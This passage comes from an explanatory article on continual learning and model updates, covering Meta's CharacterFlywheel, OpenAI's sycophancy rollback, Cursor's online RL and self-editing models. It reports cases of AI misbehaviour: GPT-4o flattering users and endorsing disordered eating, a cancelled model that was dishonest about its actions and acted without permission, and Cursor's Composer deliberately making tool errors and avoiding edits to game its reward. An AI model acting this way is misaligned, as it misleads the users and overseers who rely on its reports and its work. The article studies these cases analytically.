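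The reader also argued that stored activations could substitute for changed weights. While a model reads and writes, the software stores intermediate results for every token, and the network uses them when it processes later tokens. After the model reads a good explanation of matrices, these results could represent the new concept. Another participant pointed out that early layers can use only the results of early layers, which have had little processing. Later layers can use richer results, but fewer layers remain to build on them. The first reader agreed that current models are bad at this kind of learning, but thought that further scaling might be enough to fix this.

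The number of layers doesn't settle the question, because a model that knows arithmetic could follow a written rule for multiplying matrices one entry at a time and use it to check whether a vector is an eigenvector. No single pass would have to cover the whole subject. Byrnes accepts that a model could carry out any procedure this way, but he doesn't count that as understanding. The disagreement is about whether the model could become fluent enough to make progress with reasonable resources, and Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment.

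*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, another essay, makes a weaker version of his claim. It suggests that reading probably lets a model recombine the representations it already has, while training could form new ones.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) may be the closest existing test. Experts wrote or adapted 500 texts containing information that models were unlikely to know, such as the laws of an invented country or the rules of a new programming language, and set 1,899 tasks based on them. GPT-5.1, the best of ten models in February 2026, solved 23.7% of the tasks. In a check without the texts, a model solved less than 1%, so reading them clearly helped. The average success rate was only 11.8% on tasks that involved discovering a law from data or working within a simulated environment.

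These scores give Byrnes some support, but many failures happened simply because the models ignored parts of the text. The test also doesn't isolate new concepts, because even the laws of an invented country involve courts, contracts and precedents, which a model has learned about in pretraining. Stronger models have come out since February, so the scores are out of date.

Byrnes treats a system that keeps retraining its own weights as a different case, which he accepts would be real continual learning. But he doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights. When a reader cited a new AI system for mathematics as a reason to think otherwise, Byrnes replied that the system relied on a program that checks proofs, whereas human mathematicians had long worked without one.

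He also said that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks. That evidence looks weaker after results from November 2026. The Quantum Insider reported that a system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, on the third day of a run ("AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups", November 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, came the same month.

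Byrnes could still be right about new concepts, since proving an old conjecture is different from founding a new field. But human experts had failed to prove these conjectures with the concepts they had. Either the AI systems found new ideas, or a model can do much more with familiar concepts than his argument suggests, in which case the limit he describes would matter less in practice.

### The case for notes and long contexts

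*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a 2026 essay, argues that long contexts and good notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, since most jobs don't require anyone to invent a field. After each job, the model would write a few short memories that stay in its context, such as the language a client prefers, and longer documentation to look up when needed.

The essay estimates how long a model's context could have room for new memories. If the context holds a million tokens and the current job needs half of them, 500,000 remain for memories. Ten jobs a day at 1,000 tokens each would fill that space in 50 days. By then, a new model may be available that can shorten the old memories and perhaps hold more of them. At only 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

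Models aren't yet very good at deciding what to write down, and some bring up old notes where they don't belong. The essay proposes training them with reinforcement learning. A model would finish a task and write notes, and fresh copies of it would then attempt other tasks with those notes. The reward would depend on how well all the copies did, with a penalty for long notes. Some tasks would be unrelated to the first, so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes. The essay only sketches this method and reports no experiment.

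Notes also have advantages over training a separate model for each customer. When a better model comes out, it can use the existing notes, whereas somebody would have to retrain every customer's model. Separate models may also make it harder for the provider to process many customers' requests together.

The essay accepts that notes don't make a model more capable in general, and leaves that improvement to the next release. So it conflicts with Byrnes less than it appears to. Notes could work well for a company assistant that needs to remember clients and procedures, even if Byrnes is right that a model couldn't learn linear algebra from them.

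### Choosing a method

The best choice depends on what the model has to learn and how often that will change.

| Situation | Better choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Facts change often, need deleting, or are private to some users | Retrieval | The firm can change or restrict individual documents |
| The answer depends on connections throughout one document | The whole document in context | A search may miss some of the relevant passages |
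| Similar tasks keep coming back, with feedback | Written notes | A correction can help on the next attempt, even with another model |
| The model needs a consistent format, or a pattern shown by many examples | SFT | Training teaches patterns more reliably, and prompts can be shorter |
| Stable facts matter in a very large number of requests | Training on rewritten text | The initial cost is spread over many answers |
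| The model needs a large body of unfamiliar concepts | Possibly training | Reading may not be enough, but direct evidence is lacking |

A developer can also combine the methods, though the results depend on what the training teaches. In the 2023 test, training on news articles made models worse at using retrieval. However, Liu and colleagues' SFT on programming tasks made a model better at using documentation for libraries it had never seen. A firm with a changing product could therefore use SFT to teach its assistant how to work from a manual, and keep the manual in a searchable collection.

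## How developers update models already in use

A firm that keeps its manual in a searchable collection still depends on model weights that the provider can replace. To replace them, providers collect conversations, train a new checkpoint, test it and move users over to it. Supervised fine-tuning is one stage of this cycle, and in the best-documented cases developers have used it more to change how a model answers than to add facts.

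### From conversations to a new checkpoint

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full description of the cycle, covering 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted people to use the characters more often and for longer, so the results provide little evidence about accuracy.

After each release, Meta uses software to remove conversations that fail privacy and safety checks, drop prompts that closely resemble others, and balance the rest so that, for example, no character supplies more than 3% of the conversations. Paid annotators compare pairs of answers, mark needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor answers. Meta then trains reward models on the comparisons, much as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

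The next step produces SFT data. For each user's prompt, a model writes several new answers, and a reward model scores them. The program keeps the best answer if its score passes a threshold, a method called rejection sampling. Models therefore write most of the answers in the SFT data, though annotators rewrite some. If a user told a character that Okoro now runs Tarn Logistics, that fact would help later users only if it appeared in an answer that the reward model scored highly or that an annotator had rewritten.

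Meta adds examples of safe behavior, tool use and corrected failures, and the original SFT data for Llama 3.1. It fine-tunes Llama 3.1 70B on this mixture, then uses direct preference optimization (DPO) to train it on a small set of better and worse answers to the same prompts, and finishes with reinforcement learning. Because training starts from Llama and not from the previous release, damage from one update can carry over to the next only through training text that earlier versions wrote.

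Including the old SFT data, a form of replay, only partly protected Llama's abilities. The seventh version scored 79.5% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 83.6% for Meta's own Llama assistant of the same size. On hard mathematics problems, the scores were 50.5% and 68.0%, respectively.

Targeted examples worked well for specific faults. Meta's model often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. Meta collected such failures from real use, built SFT and DPO examples from them, and corrected a bias towards English in the reward model. The failure rate on a difficult test set fell from 75% to 1.5%, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of SFT from the effects of DPO and the reward model correction.

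Each candidate then goes through automatic tests, safety review and a seven-day A/B test, which assigns users at random and typically sends 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the old one. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch in July 2024 increased both how many people used the characters and how much they used them.

The exception was version 12, which had looked excellent beforehand. A reward model trained on public conversations scored its answers above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had exploited the first reward model's mistakes. Meta now treats a rate above 65% as a warning.

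### What users can see and control

Users see almost none of this process. They may hear when a provider withdraws a model, as in November 2026, when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6. Some users thought its replacement, GPT-6.2, was worse, according to *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026). But providers can release smaller updates under the same model name, with little or no explanation.

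Users have some control over whether their conversations become training data. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* states that sharing conversations for training is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, and that users can turn it off. Temporary chats aren't used for training. By default, OpenAI also doesn't train on conversations from business accounts or text sent through its API.

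OpenAI may still train on some conversations from users who have opted out. It says that clicking thumbs up or thumbs down may release the entire conversation for training. It may also use sessions in its Trusted Access programs, which support sensitive work such as cybersecurity.

Anthropic asks users of its consumer products whether it may train on their chats. If they agree, it keeps new and resumed chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. It filters or disguises sensitive data. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but doesn't change models already trained on it.

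These rules affect what a provider can teach its models. If the firm with the weather stations uses a business account, its programmers' corrections about `open_feed` won't normally enter the provider's training data. Ratings come only from people who choose to give them, and someone who rates an answer highly may not know whether it is true.

### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

Since providers disclose so little, outsiders have tried to detect updates from models' answers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March but only 2.4% in June.

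Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would get full marks. They tried 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves. The March version called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. In their view, the model had changed its default guess and had never been testing for divisors. They argued that a change in behavior is not evidence that a model has lost an ability.

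A revised version of the study used 500 primes and 500 composites and covered more tasks. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4.

| Test | March (%) | June (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, correct answers | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| Programming problems, code that passed as written | 52 | 10 |
| The same code after removing extra text | 52 | 70 |
| Medical exam questions, correct answers | 86.6 | 82.4 |
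| Opinion questions, share answered | 97.6 | 22.1 |
| Questions requiring several searches, correct answers | 1.2 | 37.8 |

The 84.0% can be reconciled with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding. If the March version again got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have classified about 70% of the composites correctly. About two-thirds of the composites in Chen and colleagues' range are even or end in 5, which makes them easy to spot, and Narayanan and Kapoor had deliberately left such numbers out. The March version may have identified the easy composites and defaulted to "prime" for most of the others.

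The March version wrote out the step-by-step reasoning that the prompt asked for, but the June version skipped it, so the average response shrank from 638 characters to four. The reasoning had been useful, since the March version scored only 59.6% when the prompt didn't ask for it. The study can't rule out that a different prompt would have brought the reasoning back in June.

The programming results support the distinction between behavior and ability more clearly. The June version wrote better code but put formatting marks around it, which stopped it from running. Formatting also accounted for part of the large gain on search questions, since the software running the searches often couldn't read the March version's replies.

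For a company whose product depends on the model, such a change can be as disruptive as a lost skill. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that OpenAI offered software developers fixed copies of its models but kept each available for only a few months. They attribute the changes to fine-tuning in general. OpenAI hadn't disclosed what it had changed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether SFT, reinforcement learning or something else was responsible.

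### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a later update in much more detail because it had to withdraw that update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, mostly to its personality and helpfulness. For each one, OpenAI fine-tuned a pretrained model on good answers written by people or existing models, then applied reinforcement learning with several reward signals. Teams often tested small changes separately before combining them.

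The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily).

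Adding two new reward signals can make a flattering answer score higher than a candid one, even when adding just one would not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user plans to put all their savings into a doubtful business. The main reward signal gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while two new signals each give the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.8. If the developer adds one new signal with a weight of 20%, the candid answer still wins by 0.64 to 0.56. If the developer adds both at 20% each, the main signal's weight falls to 60% and the flattering answer wins by 0.62 to 0.58.

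The updated model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but nobody explicitly reported it during this testing, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company gave more weight to the users' positive response than to the testers' doubts and released the update.

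The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. It measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings and by which answers users preferred, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to do well.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user pretending to have an eating disorder, who had asked for them. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a quick remedy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

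OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The fuller account appeared on May 2 and promised several changes in procedure:

- Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a release even when the measurements look good.
- Release tests include sycophancy, and hands-on testing counts for more.
- Some updates go first to volunteers.
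- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

The fault OpenAI identified was in the reinforcement learning stage, where the ratings served as a reward, not as SFT examples. SFT was part of the same training process, but neither account attributes the fault to the SFT data. OpenAI doesn't say at which stage it added the more recent data, and it reports no experiment that removes one change at a time, so we don't know how much each change contributed. The case is therefore not evidence that SFT makes models sycophantic.

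There is some evidence that OpenAI kept its promise about blocking releases. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes acted without asking permission.

### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

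A habit can also pass from one model to the next through the training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one that looked harmless, a growing tendency to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, and it rose further with GPT-5.4.

OpenAI found that "Nerdy", a personality users could choose, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. It mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the reward tended to score answers with goblins or gremlins above other answers to the same problem.

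The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But during training, goblins became more common both with and without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. A later section discusses why training spreads like this.

OpenAI suggests that SFT then helped sustain the model's habit of mentioning goblins. Reinforcement learning made the model write about goblins more often, some of its answers became SFT examples, and training on those examples made further mentions more likely. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Further checks found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as frogs, though most of the mentions of frogs were justified.

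This explanation is plausible, but finding the words in the data doesn't show how much the data contributed. The habit had already spread beyond the Nerdy instructions during reinforcement learning, so that spread didn't require reusing answers in SFT. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, which suggests that it inherited the habit in some way. However, GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected it too. To measure the effect of SFT, OpenAI would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the creature examples and one without, and it reports no such comparison.

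OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, so the company added an instruction against goblins to the prompt there.

Meta had a similar problem with "OMG", "LOL" and "mind blown". It wrote a program to remove or thin out such phrases in its SFT data and its reinforcement learning prompts, and the phrases became 60% less common in public use. This is better evidence that cleaning the data helps, though it also reflects changes to both kinds of training.

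### New checkpoints within hours

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, updates some of its models much faster. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The training signal is whether the programmer accepts a suggestion. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

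0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent when p is below 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed, but programmers had far fewer bad ones to dismiss.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company releases a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, runs a set of tests, and deploys the checkpoint if the tests show no serious decline. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

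Both systems use reinforcement learning, not SFT. The cycle can run so quickly because nobody has to write correct answers, but rejecting `load_station` doesn't teach the model that `open_feed` is correct. SFT on the programmer's corrected code could teach it that, but somebody would have to select and check the examples.

The model can also find ways to earn rewards without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer tried to use a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make such errors deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

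At one checkpoint every five hours, Cursor could release more than 30 in the seven days Meta spends on a single A/B test. Even at that speed, tests before deployment can catch sudden failures, but a slow change in behavior, like the spread of goblins, could pass through many checkpoints before anyone noticed.

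## Training a model automatically on its own use

Cursor's rewards record whether programmers liked a piece of code, but not what they wanted instead. Users often say what they wanted, though. After rejecting `load_station`, a programmer may type "use `open_feed`, and give it the time zone". Several recent systems try to turn corrections, failed attempts or whole documents into weight changes without a person preparing each update. Some results are good, but the tests are small, and most use simulated users or short reading passages.

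### Learning from the user's next message

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a personal agent on whatever the user writes after each of its answers. A second copy of the model, acting as a judge, reads the answer and the user's next message, then rates the answer several times as good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0). The majority rating becomes a reward for reinforcement learning.

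The judge also decides whether the message contains a usable correction. The programmer's message about `open_feed` does, unlike "Thanks, looks good", so the judge condenses it into a short hint. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and calculates which tokens become more probable. It then trains the model to favour those tokens without the hint, which is a form of self-distillation. The model can therefore learn the right function name without anyone writing a training example.

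A bad hint could push the model far in the wrong direction, so the system compares several hints and uses the one that changes the model's most likely tokens the least. It also caps the push on any single token.

To test this, the researchers had another model, Qwen3-32B, play three users who gave the agent work based on school mathematics problems. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written and objected to bold text, numbered lists and boxed answers. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted friendly phrases such as "well done". The users didn't mention these preferences in the first message of a session. The table shows the average number of sessions before the agent's first answer satisfied the user in three sessions in a row.

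| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Rewards only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Notes (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Notes (Cognee) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

When each user had a separate model, training the weights was no faster than keeping notes, although notes take up context space. It was faster only when the users shared a model. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the three users' wishes were related. If one user had wanted long answers and another short ones, sharing might have slowed learning.

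All three wishes concerned style, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can teach facts, such as a function's name. Hints would matter most for teaching facts, but training on hints alone was slow, partly because many messages contain no correction. The judge also rewards whatever seems to satisfy the user. It rewarded the agent for helping a student hide their use of AI, and it could reward flattery, as OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings did.

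### Training overnight on the day's work

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep-Time Training*, wait until the user has stopped working, then train the agent on that day's tasks. Small agents fail most complicated tasks, so their records contain few good examples to imitate and few successes for reinforcement learning to reward. The method uses a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to repair the failures. Each night it goes through these steps:

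1. The agent attempts each of the day's tasks four times from the same starting point. The program takes the first two records, whether or not they succeeded.
2. The stronger model rewrites each record as a complete, corrected series of actions, keeping the steps that were right.
3. The program resets the environment and carries out the rewritten actions, so the tool results in the example are ones the tools really returned. If something goes wrong, the stronger model revises the actions and the program tries again.
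4. The program accepts the example if it passes the stronger model's review and a set of automatic checks. These look for invalid tool calls, unresolved errors and requirements in the user's request that the agent hasn't met.
5. SFT trains the agent on the accepted examples. As usual, the loss counts only the agent's own text.
6. For reinforcement learning, the agent attempts each task twice more. The stronger model finds the earliest mistake in each attempt and replaces that one action, and the agent carries on from there by itself. This repeats until the attempt passes review or the program gives up on it.

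A separate call to the stronger model then gives each original and repaired attempt a reward R of 0 or 1. The program calculates each attempt's advantage as GRIN does, then divides it by the standard deviation of the rewards for that task. Suppose both original attempts fail and both repaired ones succeed. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the failures get an advantage of −1 and the successes +1. Without the repairs, all the rewards would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from the task.

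The agent starts the next day with the new weights. The program doesn't replay earlier days' records, so anything the agent learned from them has to remain in the weights.

### Four days with an invented user

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark around an invented start-up founder with fixed habits who uses 33 simulated services, including email, a calendar and travel booking. The benchmark has 40 kinds of task. Twenty appear on each of four days, in a new version each time, and the agent trains on these after each of the first three days. The other 20 appear only on the fourth day and test whether the training helps with unfamiliar work.

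The founder has three preferences for each kind of task. For email replies, the agent should leave the reply as a draft, summarise the background first, and point out open questions. The training prompts state one preference a day, so after three days the agent has seen all three.

The score multiplies three fractions: how much of the task the agent completed, how efficiently it worked, and how well it followed the preferences. An agent that completes 90% of a task, takes five steps when four would be enough, and follows two of the three preferences scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.67, or 48%. The table gives average scores in per cent after three nights of training.

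| Model | ReasoningBank (notes) | MemEvolve (notes) | OpenClaw-RL | Sleep-Time Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.8 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.0 | 30.1 | 31.6 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14.0 | 13.8 | 13.7 | 21.0 |

On the 20 unfamiliar kinds of task, the smallest model scored 26.4% with Sleep-Time Training and at most 12.8% with the other methods. It also needed both stages of training. Its overall score was 24.3% with SFT alone and 23.7% with reinforcement learning alone.

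The comparison favours Sleep-Time Training in some ways. The version of OpenClaw-RL in the table learned only from rewards based on tool results, without the hints from users' messages. All the methods used GPT-5.6-Luna, but only Sleep-Time Training had it write complete solutions, so part of the gain is probably distillation from a stronger model. This would also explain why the models with four and nine billion weights scored about the same after Sleep-Time Training, although the larger one was about ten points ahead under every other method. GPT-5.6-Luna also graded about two-thirds of the checks in the benchmark, so the agents may have learned to produce work that this particular model grades highly.

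The researchers also tested whether the agent still followed the preferences when the prompt didn't mention any. The smallest model scored 39.3%, which is 96.3% of its score when the prompt stated one preference. This is weak evidence that the weights had stored the preferences, because the ordinary test prompt already left out two of the three, so removing the last one couldn't change much. The methods based on notes didn't lose anything either, with MemEvolve staying at 20.6% and ReasoningBank rising from 20.9% to 23.5%. The trained agent's large lead over them when no preferences were stated is more informative, though the combined score doesn't show how much of that lead came from following preferences.

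After the third night, the smallest model still scored 45.4% on the first day's tasks and 48.4% on the second day's. These scores don't measure whether the training damaged unrelated abilities, such as mathematics or refusing harmful requests. Four days is also too short to show what happens after months of nightly updates, or when the user's preferences change.

Real services would be harder to train on than simulated ones because the method has to reset the environment many times for each task. A program can reset a simulated mailbox, but it can't take back a real email or restore yesterday's hotel prices. A firm would need a faithful copy of every service its agent uses, or have to limit training to work it can safely repeat, such as running code.

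Training took between 12 and 21 GPU-hours a day, depending on the model, or about 1.5 to 2.6 hours on a machine with eight GPUs. This is short enough to run overnight, but eight GPUs are a lot of hardware for one user, and these figures don't include the cost of the stronger model.

### Models that write their own training data

SEAL does not use the stronger model. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B short passages from SQuAD and had it list the implications of each, which they call a self-edit. For the notice about Tarn Logistics, a self-edit might include that Okoro had worked there for over ten years before becoming chief executive.

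SEAL then uses SFT to train a LoRA adapter on the passage and the list, and tests whether the adapted model can answer questions about the passage without seeing it. It repeats this for five lists per passage and keeps the list that led to the most correct answers. It then fine-tunes the original model on the lists it kept, to teach the model to write good training text like them.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers after two rounds with 50 passages each. The right-hand column comes from training on 200 passages together.

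| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the untrained model's lists | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's lists | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and SEAL's lists | 47.0 | 43.8 |

A small model learned to write training text for itself that was as useful as text from a much larger model. But Tang and colleagues got much better results on the same passages with fixed prompts and far more text, so the amount of text seems to matter more than training the model to write it.

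SEAL is also slow, because it has to train and test an adapter for every list. Each list takes 30 to 45 seconds, so the 500 lists in the two rounds would take four to six hours if run one after another. The method needs questions with known answers for every passage the model practises on, and a firm's internal documents don't come with them. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions itself while the passage is still in its context.

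In a second experiment, a model with one billion weights chose its own training settings for visual puzzles, such as the learning rate and whether to add rotated copies of the examples. The share of its choices that led to a correct solution rose from 20% to 72.5% with practice. The researchers tested it on only eight puzzles, though, and had picked ones they knew the right settings could solve.

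### Choosing which layers to change

When SEAL updated a model on one passage after another, the model gradually forgot the earlier passages. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor, SCoL, which tries to prevent this by having the model choose which layers will store each passage. SCoL prompts Qwen2.5-7B to name up to ten of its 28 layers, then trains adapters in those layers only. The training text comes from a model already trained with SEAL.

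During practice, the model proposes ten sets of layers for each passage, and the program tries them all. The reward for a set is

r = accuracy on the new passage − λ × average drop on earlier passages

where λ sets how much forgetting counts. The program keeps the update with the highest reward and moves on to the next passage. After 50 passages, it trains the original model to prefer the sets of layers that earned more. The table shows accuracy in per cent on a separate series of 100 passages. The "afterwards" column covers the earlier passages, once the model had gone through the whole series.

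| Method | Right after each update | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| SEAL | 13.7 | 1.3 |
| SCoL, ignoring forgetting (λ = 0) | 34.3 | 14.6 |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.8 | 20.1 |
| SCoL (λ = 1) | 35.4 | 20.5 |

SCoL caused much less forgetting than SEAL, but after 100 updates the model answered fewer questions about the passages than it would have without training. Always changing the last ten layers preserved almost as much, so the model's choice of layers mainly helped it learn each new passage.

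SCoL did better in a test that more closely resembles receiving a long document in pieces. The model trained on one piece at a time, then answered a question about the whole document without seeing the document again. For documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, it scored 42.3%, compared with 38.0% for the ordinary model with the document in its context. For documents up to twice as long, it scored 37.0% and the ordinary model scored 35.5%. These results come from only 40 and 20 documents, respectively, so the differences may be due to chance.

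### Producing an adapter directly from a document

SEAL and SCoL run a new round of training for every passage. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, can avoid this. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained one that produces a LoRA adapter from a document in less than a second.

Training the hypernetwork is slow, but the developer does it only once, on a large collection of documents with questions. For a document c, a question x and an answer y, the hypernetwork learns to minimise

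KL( p(y | x, c) ‖ p_adapted(y | x) )

The left side is the ordinary model with the document in its context, and the right side is the same model with the adapter and no document. The hypernetwork therefore learns to imitate the result of self-distillation without running it each time.

To produce an adapter, the software runs the document through the language model, whose weights stay fixed. The hypernetwork takes the representations at each layer and outputs the small rank-8 matrices A and B for that layer. The software splits long documents into chunks and stacks the matrices for each chunk, which is equivalent to adding the chunks' corrections together. A document of five chunks therefore gets an adapter of rank 40. The hypernetwork processes each chunk separately, so it may miss connections between distant parts of a document.

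Gemma 2, a model with two billion weights, scored 82.5% as high on SQuAD with the adapters as it did with the passage in its context. Charakorn and colleagues found that the adapters did better than ordinary distillation when both had little time and computing power. Training on large amounts of rewritten text comes closer to the score with the passage in context, but is far slower.

It can also save memory. In one test, the model had to find a four-digit number hidden in filler text. The adapters worked almost perfectly for texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times as much as Gemma 2 can read at once. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the ordinary model needed over 12 gigabytes of extra memory to answer, while the adapted one needed less than 50 megabytes. However, finding one number in filler is much easier than understanding a manual of the same length.

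A separate adapter for each document also avoids some of the problems of repeated training. A firm can delete the adapter for an outdated document and make a new one without disturbing the others. Questions that require several documents are harder to handle. *Latent Merger* (2026) addresses this by combining the hypernetwork's internal codes for the documents before turning them into a single adapter.

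Other researchers give the hypernetwork different inputs. *vSFT* (2026) uses one to update an agent's weights from a supervisor's comments, which would suit the programmer's remark about `open_feed`. In *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), Khan, Ramji and colleagues generate adapters from the user's question alone. Their system can produce several adapters for one question and choose the answer most of the adapted models agree on. These adapters help the model use what it already knows, since a question doesn't contain the facts needed to answer it.

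Most of these experiments use small models, but *Internalizer* (2026) describes a hypernetwork for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights. Given the correct preceding tokens, the adapted model predicted the next token of an unseen document correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. This test measures recitation and doesn't show whether the model can answer questions about the document. The developers call the hypernetwork a basis for further training, not a finished model.

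### A model that edits its own weights

All the methods so far calculate weight changes with gradients, either for each update or when training a hypernetwork. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues blocked gradients and let a model edit its weights by writing code. They gave the model, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights, its own marked answers to math practice problems. It could inspect and change its weights in Python and run itself up to 20 times to compare the edited version with the original.

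The model's best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it hadn't seen. The edit added 0.5 to one group of numbers in each of the model's 48 linear-attention layers, which carry information along the text. This helped the model finish more of its answers before running out of tokens, but taught it no new mathematics. In one case, the original model had repeated a single sentence 549 times.

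The researchers ran eight sessions in which the model had to check its edit on reserved problems before submitting it. In five, it withdrew without submitting. The three submitted edits gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, in that order, and the smallest gain could have been chance. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on one another, although Fan and colleagues present this as a model that keeps getting better. The procedure also didn't compare a new edit with the one already in use. The second edit did better than the third in the preliminary check, by 6.6 points to 2.5, so the steady rise was partly luck.

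Smaller models in the same family couldn't do this. The two-billion-weight model made no edit, the four-billion-weight model broke itself and then withdrew its changes, and the nine-billion-weight model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The smaller models mostly added random noise, whereas the largest model measured differences between its finished and unfinished answers and tested its ideas. This suggests that the ability improves with size, but the evidence comes from only one family of models and very few sessions.

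This kind of editing is therefore not yet an alternative to SFT for teaching facts. A model can correct a general fault, such as failing to stop, with one small change, but to add a fact like Okoro's appointment it would have to work out a specific change by hand. A person can, however, read and undo an edit written as code. Fan and colleagues recommend that a person approve every version after safety and performance tests, though whether anyone can certify a model that keeps changing is a separate question.

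### What companies offer

The start-up Engram promotes the idea of a model that is always training. In *Memory and Continual Learning*, a podcast interview published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, founders Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin describe training a separate model for each team in a company, using the team's documents, its conversations with agents and its feedback. Engram mostly trains adapters, and its methods include SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. It names Notion, Microsoft and the legal AI company Harvey as partners.

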